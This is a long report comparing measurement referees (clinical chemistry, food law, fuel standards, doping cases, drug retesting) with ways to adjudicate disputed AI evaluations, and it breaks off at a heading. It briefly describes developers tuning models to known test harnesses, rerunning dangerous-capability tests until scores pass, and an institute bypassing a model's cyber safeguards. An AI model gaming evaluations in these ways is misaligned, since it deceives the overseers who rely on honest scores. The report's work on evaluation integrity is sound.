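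To pass, a method needs at least 75% of its results within 25% of the target. Beckman Coulter's test failed and the other three methods passed. The limit is wide enough that two methods can both pass and give the same patient different diagnoses. For a sample at 50 nmol/L, a common cut-off for deficiency, any result from about 38 to 62 counts as acceptable.

*Concerning the vitamin D reference range* reports that DEQAS results became substantially more consistent after NIST released a reference material in 2008. Other changes may explain some of the improvement, since new tests and many new participants arrived during the same period.

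Inconsistent measurements also made it harder to decide what level of vitamin D counts as deficient, as Chris Sempos of the National Institutes of Health told the expert panel behind *The vitamin D paradox in Black Americans*. If studies used tests that give different results for the same sample, researchers can't tell whether their conclusions about health differ because of the patients or because of the tests. *Exploring Vitamin D Trends Through Big Data Analysis* describes how researchers can correct some old surveys by measuring a batch of the stored samples again with a reference method.

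### When the test sample misleads

Even when a reference method has assigned a sample an exactly correct value, the sample is useful for checking other methods only if it is commutable, meaning that it behaves like patients' blood in every method.

Suppose a test correctly measures 50 nmol/L in a patient's sample, but measures only 40 in a processed sample whose true value is also 50. The laboratory fails its check, and if it raises its calibration by a quarter to compensate, its results for every patient will be 25% too high. Conversely, a test that reads patients 20% too high may pass because the processing lowers its result for the check sample to exactly 50.

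NIST ran into this problem with its first reference material for vitamin D, SRM 972, which consisted of four pools of serum with carefully measured values. NIST diluted one pool with horse serum to lower its concentration and added vitamin D compounds to two others. Some immunoassays reacted differently to these pools than to ordinary human serum. So even though the certified values were sound, a bad result on the material did not show that a test was wrong for patients. NIST left horse serum out of the replacement, SRM 972a.

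Manufacturers can use non-commutability as an excuse, though. *Automated Competitive Protein‐Binding Assay for Total 25‐OH Vitamin D* evaluated a Roche test using DEQAS results from 2011 to 2013, and left out two samples to which the organisers had added related compounds. This was reasonable because the comparison covered only unaltered samples, but one of the added compounds also occurs naturally in patients and can interfere with immunoassays, so a bad result on that sample might have pointed to a real weakness. To find out whether the test material caused a failure, somebody has to run it and patients' samples side by side through several methods. AI developers can similarly complain that a test is unrealistic, and evaluators could check this by comparing performance on the test with performance on real work.

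### A test with no common measurand

Hospitals diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring cardiac troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Chemists still have no complete reference system for one type, troponin I, because it circulates alone, bound to other proteins, and in fragments, in proportions that change in the hours after a heart attack. Manufacturers use antibodies that attach to different parts of the protein, so each test measures a somewhat different mixture.

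NIST made a reference material for this test too, but it worked with only some of the commercial tests. Without a common scale, each test has its own cut-off, usually the level that 99% of healthy people fall below. Two widely used tests have cut-offs of about 26 and 47 ng/L. A result of 35 ng/L would be high on the first test and normal on the second, and both readings could be right.

Doctors cope by using the cut-off for their own hospital's test and by measuring twice, some hours apart, to see whether the level is rising. This works as long as the patient stays with one laboratory, but fails if a doctor compares numbers from two hospitals without checking which tests they use. The same is true of AI evaluators with different harnesses, except that hardly any have data from real use to help them derive a cut-off.

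### Could an AI evaluation be a reference method?

Evaluators could write a reference protocol for AI fairly quickly. It would fix the tasks, the harness, the token budget and the scoring rule, and define the measurand as the share of tasks that a model completes under exactly those conditions. The toy-safety standard for lead works this way. AI has some advantages over chemistry, because two laboratories can run identical software and an open-weight model doesn't spoil in storage. The IFCC network, by contrast, must keep its blood samples at −84 °C. A fixed protocol would have prevented the joint testing pilot's disagreement over school mathematics.

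A reference method would work much less well for a claim about the most a model can do. In chemistry, when a routine method disagrees with the reference method, people presume the routine method is wrong. For an AI model's maximum ability, the presumption should often be the opposite. Suppose the reference protocol found that a model could break into 5 of 20 simulated networks, and an evaluator with a better harness got it into 12 without cheating. The evaluator would have shown that the model can break into at least 12, so the reference result would be too low. A fixed protocol can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can do, but its result isn't grounds for rejecting a higher one obtained without cheating.

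Models also change quickly, whereas the equation for HbA1c has lasted because haemoglobin does not change. Changing the harness affects some models' scores more than others', so a conversion between harnesses that worked for one model might fail for the next.

Commutability would be a problem too. An evaluator could check its set-up on an old open-weight model with well-established scores, much as a laboratory uses a reference material, but a new model might respond to the set-up differently. For example, larger token budgets hardly helped the models in the international network's hacking exercise but helped newer ones a great deal. An evaluator that tested its budget only on the older models could have concluded that a small budget was enough.

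A public protocol also conflicts with the need to keep test questions out of models' training data. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the international network (now using the acronym AAIMES) recommends holding back part of each test set and suggests that impartial third parties, including its own members, keep the withheld part. It warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may need to withhold most of a set, though how much is still an open question.

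HbA1c laboratories replace their reference mixtures using a procedure that could also help with replacing old questions. They measure each new batch as an ordinary sample for a year, use it as the calibrator in the second year, and check it again in the third, so three batches always overlap. A holder of secret questions could similarly run each new set alongside the current one, on the same models, before switching. This would be expensive because each new set would need many questions to measure scores precisely. In the network's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Narrowing this to about ±2 points would take roughly 1,400 questions.

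The most serious gap is the lack of evidence linking scores to outcomes. The United States kept its HbA1c scale, the NGSP's, despite a better-defined rival because trials had tied its numbers to patients' health, so a doctor who sees 7% or 9% knows roughly what it means for the patient's risk. No comparable study links a model's score on simulated networks to attacks on real hospitals. A reference protocol for AI would therefore start out as an arbitrary scale, as the NGSP's was, but without the trials that justified keeping the NGSP's.

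### What the new guidance fixes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guide on AI 800-2, NIST's 2026 guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and together the two documents address many of the avoidable errors. The network takes three design principles from NIST: comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs. It also tells evaluators to number each version of a test and to record the model's version, the hosting provider and whether safeguards were on. With these records, two sides could at least tell whether they had measured the same thing.

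The network's advice on comparability would help settle disputes about scoring. It says that evaluators should judge all answers by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. This is sensible, but it means two evaluators can both follow the guide and get different scores. The guide doesn't name one protocol as the reference, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Many of the most important disputes are about agents, but the guide excludes tests of agents and refers readers to NIST's guidance and other documents for those.

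AI evaluation is still far from having a reference value, as the guide's advice on detecting a faulty copy of a model shows. It suggests trying a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. This is a good way to catch a badly broken server, but with only five questions, each answer moves the score by 20 points. An evaluator also can't use the developer's score as the standard when that score is in dispute.

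The Network also cautions that overly rigid standards for evaluations could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Gaming is a real risk because a developer that knows the exact harness and budget can tune its model to them. Chemists have less reason to worry about gaming, because a manufacturer that tunes its test to pass a check still can't change the patients' blood.

Scoring is probably the best place to try a reference method, which would be careful marking by several human experts using narrow written criteria. This is too slow for thousands of answers, just as the IFCC's method is too slow for hospitals, but evaluators could use it on a sample to check the AI judges that do the routine scoring. The network's guide already recommends comparing these judges with humans. Expert marking would have exposed the lenient judge in the Japanese part of the joint tests. The experts would first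 have to agree, though, and the human annotators in those tests sometimes didn't. Where people disagree about what counts as safe, evaluators would have to define it in the scoring rule before anyone could measure a judge's accuracy.

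## How does a referee laboratory decide a single disputed result?

When two laboratories disagree, a referee laboratory makes the measurement that decides between them. Under British food law, a business that disputes an official result can have the same food tested a third time, by a scientist whom Parliament chose long before the dispute began. By contrast, under the American CLIA rules, a medical laboratory can appeal against a sanction without anyone measuring the sample again.

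### The Government Chemist

In the UK, the referee is the Government Chemist, whose laboratory became "referee analyst" under the Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875. The duty now comes from the Food Safety Act 1990 and from older Acts on agriculture, medicines, and farm and garden chemicals. The government funds the office's work. The office is housed in LGC, a company that also houses the UK's national laboratory for chemical and biological measurement.

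An officer who takes a formal food sample divides it into three parts before any dispute arises. The authority tests one, the business can have the second tested, and the third is stored for the referee, the Government Chemist. The Government Chemist accepts the third part from the authority, from the business if a dispute has arisen after it tested its own part, or by court order once legal proceedings have begun. Because all three parts come from one sample, the two sides can't easily blame their disagreement on having tested different food. But if the sample was unrepresentative, all three parts will be misleading.

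The referee works more slowly than an ordinary laboratory. According to the Government Chemist (2025), its usual analysis practically amounts to revalidating the method for each case. A second scientist watches the significant steps. Statisticians independently check the data for bias and outliers and, if needed, calculate a measurement uncertainty for that case. A qualified officer signs the certificate, and only the Government Chemist or the deputy can countersign it.

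The Government Chemist (2015) described referee analysis as independent expert analysis and interpretation that helps to avoid or resolve a dispute, and knew of no legal definition of the term. In court, the Government Chemist's certificate is expert evidence, so the judge or magistrates still decide whether anyone broke the law. Many disputes end before they reach court. In its strategy for 2020–2023, the Government Chemist reported 10 to 15 referee cases a year, with savings in court costs of about £150,000 per case.

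The number of disputes referred to the Government Chemist varies a lot. Food Safety News' *Government Chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021) reported only seven cases in twelve months. Cases surged later in 2021, with many similar disputes about genetically modified products. They fell in 2023 and rose again in 2024.

One of the 2024 cases concerned frozen okra that officials had detained at the border because of acephate, a pesticide. The importer disputed the finding. The referee tested the okra in three batches on separate days and found 0.021 mg/kg, with a 95% range of 0.013 to 0.030. The whole range was above the legal limit of 0.01, so the referee confirmed the violation.

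In another case, about a different pesticide in basmati rice, the referee found less than 0.004 mg/kg against a limit of 0.01 mg/kg and reported it as not detected. A third case, about a pesticide in passion fruit, ended without a referee test. An official laboratory had reported 0.08 mg/kg, but it found an error in its calculation before the third part of the sample reached the referee and changed its result to "not detected".

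In a case about how much formaldehyde melamine bowls released into a test liquid, the outcome depended more on the rule than on the measurement. All three bowls released less than the limit of 15 mg/kg. They still failed, because the amount released by items that people use repeatedly must also not rise from one test to the next, and in all three bowls it rose between the first test and the second.

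### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

Fuel traders have no referee appointed by law. They rely instead on ISO 4259, a standard for judging a cargo using the known precision of a test. It centers on the reproducibility limit, R. If two competent laboratories each test the same fuel once by the same method, their results should differ by no more than R in 95% of cases.

R comes from the reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R, which combines the variation within and between laboratories. The difference between two independent results has twice the variance of one result, so its standard deviation is √2 × σ_R. About 95% of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. Therefore:

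R = 1.96 × √2 × σ_R = 2.77 σ_R

A buyer with only one result compares it with the limit in the specification (the agreed requirements for the fuel). This comparison needs a different margin because the limit is fixed and only errors in one direction matter. The margin is 1.645 σ_R, or 0.59R. The buyer can be 95% confident that the fuel fails only if the result misses the limit by more than that.

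The margin can be wide. The table's figures for marine fuel come from *Why Precision Data Matters* (Manipuzha, 2026), an article for a ship insurer, except those for sulphur, which come from *How analytical statistics lead to standard specifications*, a guide by another insurer, Gard.

| Property | Limit | A single result shows failure only if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Flash point | at least 60 °C | below 56.5 °C |
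| Density | at most 991.0 kg/m³ | above 991.9 kg/m³ |
| Aluminium and silicon | at most 60 mg/kg | above 72 mg/kg |
| Sulphur | at most 0.5% | above 0.53% |

Aluminium and silicon in fuel come from particles that can damage engines. If a shipowner's test shows 65 mg/kg, the fuel is probably over the limit, but the shipowner can't prove it with that one result.

Suppliers could exploit this by blending fuel exactly to the limit. Half of all tests would then fail, mostly by too little to support a claim. ISO 4259 addresses this by using results from several batches. If every batch were exactly on the limit, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 3%, so five in a row, however narrow, count as compelling evidence that at least one batch is bad.

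### From two results to a third laboratory

Before either side's result counts, its laboratory must show that it runs the method properly. It needs at least 30 recent control results that vary no more than the method's published precision allows. If a proficiency testing scheme exists, the laboratory's record in it must also show no persistent bias. A draft of the current edition (ISO, 2025) sets out the steps that follow.

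1. If the two results differ by R or less, the parties accept both and use the average.
2. If they differ by more than R, both are suspect. Each laboratory obtains at least three more acceptable results, and the parties compare the averages against a slightly tighter limit.
3. If the parties still disagree about whether the fuel meets the specification, they should try to negotiate. If that fails, each laboratory discards its original results and tests its own retained sample at least three times.
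4. If the new averages don't settle the matter, the laboratories compare their procedures and equipment.
5. As a last resort, the parties bring in a third laboratory that is neutral, expert and acceptable to both. All three laboratories test a common sample, normally at least three times each. If the most divergent average is close enough to the other two, the average of all three decides. Otherwise the parties discard it and use the average of the remaining two.

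The third laboratory's result is averaged with the other two, so the parties' own laboratories still influence the verdict, whereas the Government Chemist's result in effect replaces theirs.

ISO works through an example with petrol that must have an octane number of at least 95.0. Octane number measures how well petrol resists igniting too early in an engine. For this test R is 0.7, and repeat tests in one laboratory should normally agree to within 0.2. The supplier's laboratory gets 95.1 and the buyer's gets 94.7. The buyer's result is below the limit, but it would have to be below 94.6 to show failure with 95% confidence. The two results differ by 0.4, which is less than R, so both are accepted and their average is 94.9.

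The buyer is still unhappy and starts the formal procedure. The supplier's laboratory now gets 94.9, 95.1 and 95.2, an average of 95.07. The buyer's laboratory gets 94.8, 95.0 and 94.9, an average of 94.90. The averages differ by 0.17, well within the 0.57 that the procedure allows at this stage. The overall average is 94.985, which rounds to 95.0, so the petrol passes and nobody needs a third laboratory.

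The petrol passes very narrowly, and only because its average, which is below the limit, is rounded up. The example also breaks one of ISO's rules, because repeat tests should agree to within 0.2 and the supplier's lowest and highest results are 0.3 apart. Strictly, the supplier's laboratory should have discarded the 94.9 and tested again. Without that result, the supplier's average would be 95.15 and the petrol would pass without rounding, though a further test could change this.

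Buyers and sellers can also agree in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt by choosing the largest acceptable probability of passing fuel whose true value is exactly on the limit. ISO recommends a figure between 5% and 95%. At 5%, a single octane result would have to be about 95.4 to pass, but at 95%, 94.6 would be enough. This alternative was an informative annex in the draft of ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026) and is a formal part of the published edition. The developer and evaluator who disagreed over a 50% safety threshold could use a similar rule. If the danger is serious, they should choose a low probability, so that a score close to the threshold triggers the safeguards.

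### A reliable test with an unproven limit

A laboratory can measure a sample correctly and still have its result rejected if nobody can justify the limit used to judge it. This happened in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in March 2013. The federation had banned Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, for three years after a blood test in January 2011 indicated synthetic growth hormone.

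The body makes several forms of growth hormone, but the synthetic product contains only one. The test therefore measures the ratio of that form to the natural mixture, using two kits with different antibodies. The laboratory tests one portion of the athlete's blood, the A-sample, and later a second portion, the B-sample. For a violation, all four ratios, one from each kit for each sample, had to exceed the limits set by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA).

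| | Limit | A-sample | B-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

All four results were well above the limits. The federation's doping panel had believed it couldn't review a method that WADA had approved. On appeal, three arbitrators reviewed it and found the test reliable, but they weren't satisfied that WADA had set the limits correctly.

WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. It had calculated them from 45 samples for the first kit and 48 for the second, all from male athletes of African origin, whose ratios tended to be higher. That was too few samples to measure the highest 0.01% of clean athletes' ratios directly, so WADA had to assume a distribution and extrapolate. The limits depended heavily on which distribution it chose.

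WADA's experts first told the arbitrators that they had used the lognormal distribution throughout. Six months after the hearing, the federation disclosed that WADA had used the gamma distribution in the two later studies meant to confirm the limits. The arbitrators thought the lognormal distribution would have given significantly higher limits in those studies. WADA had also left out some samples as suspicious without documenting its reasons well enough, and the federation couldn't show that any outside scientist had reviewed the calculations.

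The arbitrators overturned the ban because the federation had failed to prove that the limits were correct, and the burden of proof was on the federation. They did not rule that the limits were wrong, and they accepted that better studies might confirm them. They also noted that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone.

FasterSkier reported that the decision had effectively made it impossible to prosecute anyone else using the same limits. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, WADA later had to appeal another decision that relied largely on Veerpalu's case. But the court did not reject the limits permanently. *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz* describes a later case in which different arbitrators held that Veerpalu had won essentially on technical issues, such as late and incomplete data. They did not think they had to evaluate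 the science behind the limits themselves. They weighed the expert testimony and considered the cyclist's ratios as evidence. The cyclist received an eight-year ban.

The first panel of arbitrators saw its job as deciding whether the federation could justify its limit, while the second saw its job as deciding which experts were more persuasive. An AI developer's safety threshold could face the same challenge as WADA's limits. If a company can't explain why extra safeguards start at 50% rather than 40% or 60%, an accurate score won't settle whether the threshold is right.

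### Testing until the product passes

Manufacturers often test their own products and can be tempted to repeat a test until they like the result. Suppose a bad batch of tablets has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the company tests it up to five times and stops at the first pass, the batch has an 83% chance of getting through. BioPharm International's *History OOS Problem* calls this practice "testing into compliance".

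The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories to court partly over its retesting. Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc., et al*, in February 1993. The FDA argued that a batch should fail after a single result outside the limits unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch failed only when further tests confirmed the bad result.

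Wolin accepted neither position. A bad result could come from a laboratory mistake, a production worker's mistake, or a fault in the manufacturing process. Only a laboratory mistake would justify replacing the result, so the company had to investigate before it retested. If the investigation was inconclusive, the company could retest, but only up to a limit set in advance in its written procedure.

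Barr's procedure did limit retesting. If an investigation couldn't explain a bad result from a chemical test, two more analysts tested the same sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits. Wolin rejected this too, because the right number of retests depends on the history of the product and the batch. In one case Barr had released a batch of painkillers after one failure and two passes, and Wolin wasn't satisfied with what he called a 66% chance that the passing results were right. He had good reason to want more evidence, but two passes in three tests don't give a 66% chance that a batch is good. That probability depends on how precise the test is and how often the factory makes bad batches.

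Wolin also restricted averaging. If the limits are 90 to 110, results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, although two of the three fail. In tests of whether individual tablets contain the same dose, an average hides the variation the test is meant to detect. A company also could not discard a bad batch result by drawing a fresh sample, unless it had evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative.

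The court ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it showed that its manufacturing processes were reliable. Barr also had to recall 12 of the 15 batches the FDA had challenged. The FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and added the relevant parts to its guide for inspecting drug laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. The FDA's later guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, includes cautions about averaging. BioPharm International blames "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response for turning a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

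Averaging is safer for fuel than for tablets because fuel is normally uniform. If two tests of one tank disagree, the cause is probably measurement error, and averaging reduces the random part of that error. Tablets can differ from each other, and so can an AI model's responses to the same request, so an average can hide the one response that an attacker needs. A developer could also rerun a test of dangerous capability until the score fell below the threshold, and an evaluator could rerun it until the score rose above the threshold. Both should fix the number of runs in advance and report every run.

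### What a referee needs, and where it was missing

A referee needs enough of the original sample, in its original condition. In the rice case that ended in "not detected", too little was left for the usual three batches, so the Government Chemist tested only two. The official laboratory had also mixed the rice with water before the referee received it. The referee relied on the proportions that laboratory reported, so misreported proportions would have made the referee's result wrong too.

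Even a sample kept for retesting may change. Veerpalu's ratio on the second kit was 3.07 in February and 2.00 in April. WADA argued that delay could only make a positive sample look negative, and the federation's panel accepted this. A referee in an AI dispute would need the exact model that the evaluator tested, and usually only the developer can preserve it.

Both sides also have to accept the method. ISO expects a fuel specification that lists more than one method to name one as the referee method. Otherwise, the parties must agree on one before the formal procedure starts. For some products, no suitable method exists. Dennis Eriksson, a plant geneticist writing in the Government Chemist's review of 2024, explains that a gene-edited crop can carry a DNA change that could also have arisen naturally. A laboratory may find the change but be unable to prove in court how it arose. England avoided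 part of this problem in 2023 by changing the law so that crops whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding no longer count as genetically modified.

The referee must also know how much competent laboratories normally differ. Fuel laboratories have measured this, but for some properties the difference is too large to help much. For aluminium and silicon, R is about 20 mg/kg, a third of the limit. The problem would be worse for AI evaluators. In the hypothetical exercise with four AI laboratories, R would be about 23 percentage points, so scores of 62% and 48% would both be acceptable under the fuel rules. The parties would settle on 55%, even if they wanted to know the most the model could do.

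Finally, neither side should be able to choose the referee after seeing the results. The Government Chemist meets this condition because the law names the office in advance. Barr failed it because it tested its own products and decided which results to count. The fuel procedure is also weak here because the parties must agree on a third laboratory when they are already in dispute. A supplier who has been paid and benefits from the stalemate can object to every laboratory the buyer suggests. Buyers can protect themselves by naming the laboratory in the sales contract.

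## Which body could adjudicate disputed AI evaluations?

The Government Chemist can settle disputes about food partly because Parliament named the office before anyone had a result to defend. Developers and evaluators of AI models could also name an adjudicator in advance. Several kinds of body could do the job, and they differ in who would sit on them, where their authority would come from and how much of the model they could see. None suits every dispute, because the laboratories that can rerun a test well usually lack a court's power to delay a release, and courts can't rerun tests.

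### A government institute as referee laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI or the EU's AI Office could act as a referee laboratory. Its scientists would rerun the disputed test and issue a signed result. Their authority could come from a clause in the contract between the developer and the evaluator, or from a statute, as in British food law.

Government institutes already have access that most private evaluators lack. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no vulnerabilities. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. A referee with such access could rerun the network test from the hypothetical dispute and check whether the counts of 12 and 5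 came from different budgets. But the referee would need a right to this access that the developer couldn't withdraw once it expected to lose.

The institutes also have close ties to politics. The British institute is part of a government department and answers to ministers, and CAISI has a mandate to assess foreign competition. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which would also decide on any fine. A developer that lost could blame the government's interests for the result, and the public could be just as suspicious if the developer won.

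Sometimes the institute's own finding would be in dispute. The UK institute bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request it tried, and if OpenAI had rejected that result, the institute could hardly have judged the dispute. Institutes could review each other's disputed findings, but the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, so neither could independently review that test. Singapore's institute might be a better choice, since it has run models in all the joint exercises.

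Another problem metrologists would expect is that nobody ranks above the referee to catch its mistakes. Even a reference laboratory for the diabetes test isn't accurate enough to set target values alone. An AI referee should therefore publish its logs where it can and confirm important results with a second evaluation harness.

### A panel of evaluators

The two sides could ask three or five evaluators with no stake in the dispute to rerun the test separately, instead of relying on one institute. The panel's authority would come from the contract. Every member would need access to the model, which would increase the cost and the risk of leaks.

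A panel is good at catching individual mistakes, but not mistakes its members share. Suppose each evaluator gets one test in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five only 0.9%. If half of each evaluator's errors instead come from a cause they all share, such as the same lenient AI judge, a majority of three will be wrong about 5.8% of the time and a majority of five about 5.1%. Adding more evaluators can't bring the figure below 5%.

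The harness could easily be a shared cause. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

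If every member of a panel used the standard harness, they would probably agree on a score near 63%, but their agreement wouldn't show what the model can do. A panel should therefore include at least one member who uses a different harness, much as the kilogram committee requires two independent methods. If the dispute is about the model's maximum ability, the panel should report its highest valid score instead of its average.

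### A standing committee on methods

ARC Prize's two scores don't conflict. Which one a developer should quote depends on the claim it is making, and rerunning the tests wouldn't settle that. The question therefore suits a committee that rules on methods, like the JCTLM in clinical chemistry. Members of such a committee might be evaluators, developers' scientists, statisticians and specialists in fields such as hacking or biology. They would need documents, logs and some confidential test questions, but usually not the model itself.

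Before anyone had a score to protect, the committee could decide, for example, that a claim about maximum ability requires a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. Its rulings would have little force unless contracts or regulators referred to them. The JCTLM's list of methods similarly owes much of its influence to European law.

Two failures are likely. If the committee approved several methods for the same claim, as the JCTLM can, each side could cite the one that favoured it. The committee could also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually change over years while AI capabilities change within months, and that companies optimise for whatever measure decides compliance. They suggest keeping goals stable and changing practices often. That is sensible for auditing in general, but frequent changes would give the parties more to argue about, since they would first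 have to agree on which version applied.

### An oversight board for auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American non-profit, supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it after scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions consulting for the company.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit for frontier AI. It would inspect auditors' work and set standards for them, subject to final government approval. It could also accredit auditors, revoke their credentials and fine them. Brundage and colleagues would protect the board from capture by drawing its money from diverse sources, letting several governments appoint and remove its members, and reserving significant representation for people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

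The proposal also covers three kinds of dispute between an auditor and the company it audits.

| Dispute | Proposed procedure |
|---|---|
| Access to information | Rapid escalation and independent mediation, with an adverse inference if the company refuses access without adequate justification |
| Findings | The company can correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to draft conclusions. If disagreement remains, it goes to a further procedure such as arbitration |
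| Redactions | Arbitration, or a decision by a standard-setting body once one exists |

The adverse inference is the strongest of these tools. An auditor would treat an unjustified refusal to share information as a sign that the information was unfavourable, so secrecy would count against the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite two financial auditing standards as precedents, but under those standards an auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An adverse inference goes further, and a developer with a real security concern would want a neutral party to judge whether its reason was adequate. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for fair arbitration of such disagreements.

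Brundage and colleagues want the company to get a fair hearing on the findings without being able to rewrite the conclusions. The audit record would include the company's objections and the auditor's answers where appropriate. Escalating a dispute should not significantly delay the audit. The redaction procedure would help with cases like METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The proposal doesn't specify who would appoint or pay the mediators and arbitrators, whether they could rerun a test, whether their decision would bind anyone, or what happens to a model's release during the dispute. It is also unclear whether an arbitrator could change an auditor's conclusion or only add a dissent to the report. Letting arbitrators change conclusions would make the auditor less independent, but a dissent alone wouldn't really settle the dispute.

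The board would mainly judge auditors. The closest it would come to a referee's measurement is an inspection in which a separate auditor repeats an audit with equivalent access. If the two results differed, the board would need to know how much competent auditors normally disagree to interpret the difference. In the hypothetical exercise, scores varied between the four AI laboratories with a standard deviation of 8 points. With that much variation, two competent auditors' scores would differ by more than 11 points about a third of the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that funders track how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and a board would need those figures before it punished anyone.

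They also propose tiered accreditation, with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Accreditation would help an adjudicator find suitable experts but, like proficiency testing, it wouldn't settle the dispute itself.

### A governance body with no named members

Some proposals include an adjudicator but don't design one. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which evaluators submit results with their settings, random seeds and margins of error. An independent evaluator reviews each submission, and another reruns a 2% sample. If the people involved disagree, a "designated governance body" decides from the recorded evidence and logs the outcome. The paper doesn't specify who belongs to this body, who designates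 it or what it can order.

Deciding from the record is quick and suits disputes over whether an evaluator followed its own protocol. It is less useful for determining which result is correct, because the rerun uses the original evaluator's saved set-up, and a fault in the harness or the answer key would produce the same wrong score again. The sampling rule's two requirements also conflict in a small field. Raza and colleagues want every organisation to have a submission rerun at least once per cycle, but a 2% sample can cover every organisation only if they submit an average of at least 50 results each.

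### Who would pay

A retest can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 in tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paid for the credits, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level up $1 million or more. An adjudicator that relied on the developer for this money would have the same conflict of interest that many evaluators have now.

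*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a shared fund. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

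Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for ordinary assessments, but it could also pay for retests. One company's contribution would cover at least ten $1 million audits, and probably far more retests than there are serious disputes. But contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company that lost an important case could threaten to withdraw. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial funding, so the fund would need rules to keep its founders from choosing the assessors.

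### Licensed verification organisations

American legislators have concentrated on who may check AI systems. Many of their bills use a model called the independent verification organisation. Fathom, which advocates the model, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under the model, the government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and AI companies choose whether to take part.

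| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Criteria for designating verification organisations, with a state agency to begin by 1 January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | A registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do certain audits |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | A voluntary pilot programme |
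| Virginia's Chapter 426 | Study due by 1 November 2026 | Advice on whether to create and license verification organisations |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026 | CAISI would license organisations to oversee frontier models |

The account of the California provisions is based on Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) and the digest of SB 813 published by CalMatters. The digest also describes working groups on standards and procedures, which could develop into a committee on methods. Fathom reported the Connecticut vote, and *Chapter 426* sets out the questions for Virginia's study.

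Licensing prevents some disputes by excluding incompetent verifiers, but it doesn't settle disagreements between competent ones. California's laws may not cover many disagreements over test scores, because they define a covered audit as one that examines the internal arrangements a company needs to comply with state law. An outside evaluation of a model's mathematical ability would probably not meet this definition.

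The federal draft comes closest to providing a ruling. As Fathom describes it, a verifier that found a model out of compliance or identified an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states. Those officials could then ask a court for an injunction or penalties, so a judge would make the final decision. But this process starts only when the verifier reports a problem. If the verifier approved a model and an outside evaluator disagreed, the evaluator would have to persuade the verifier or a prosecutor to act.

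A company that can choose among competing verifiers may choose a lenient one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, and Enron's auditor shows how the relationship between an auditor and its client can fail. A company could also go from one verifier to another until it got a pass, much as Barr Laboratories retested its drugs until they passed. A simple safeguard would be to make companies disclose every verifier they engage and every verdict they receive.

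CAISI could also have a conflict of interest under the federal draft. If it licensed verifiers, tested models itself and settled disputes, it would often be judging its own work or that of organisations it had approved.

### Private arbitration

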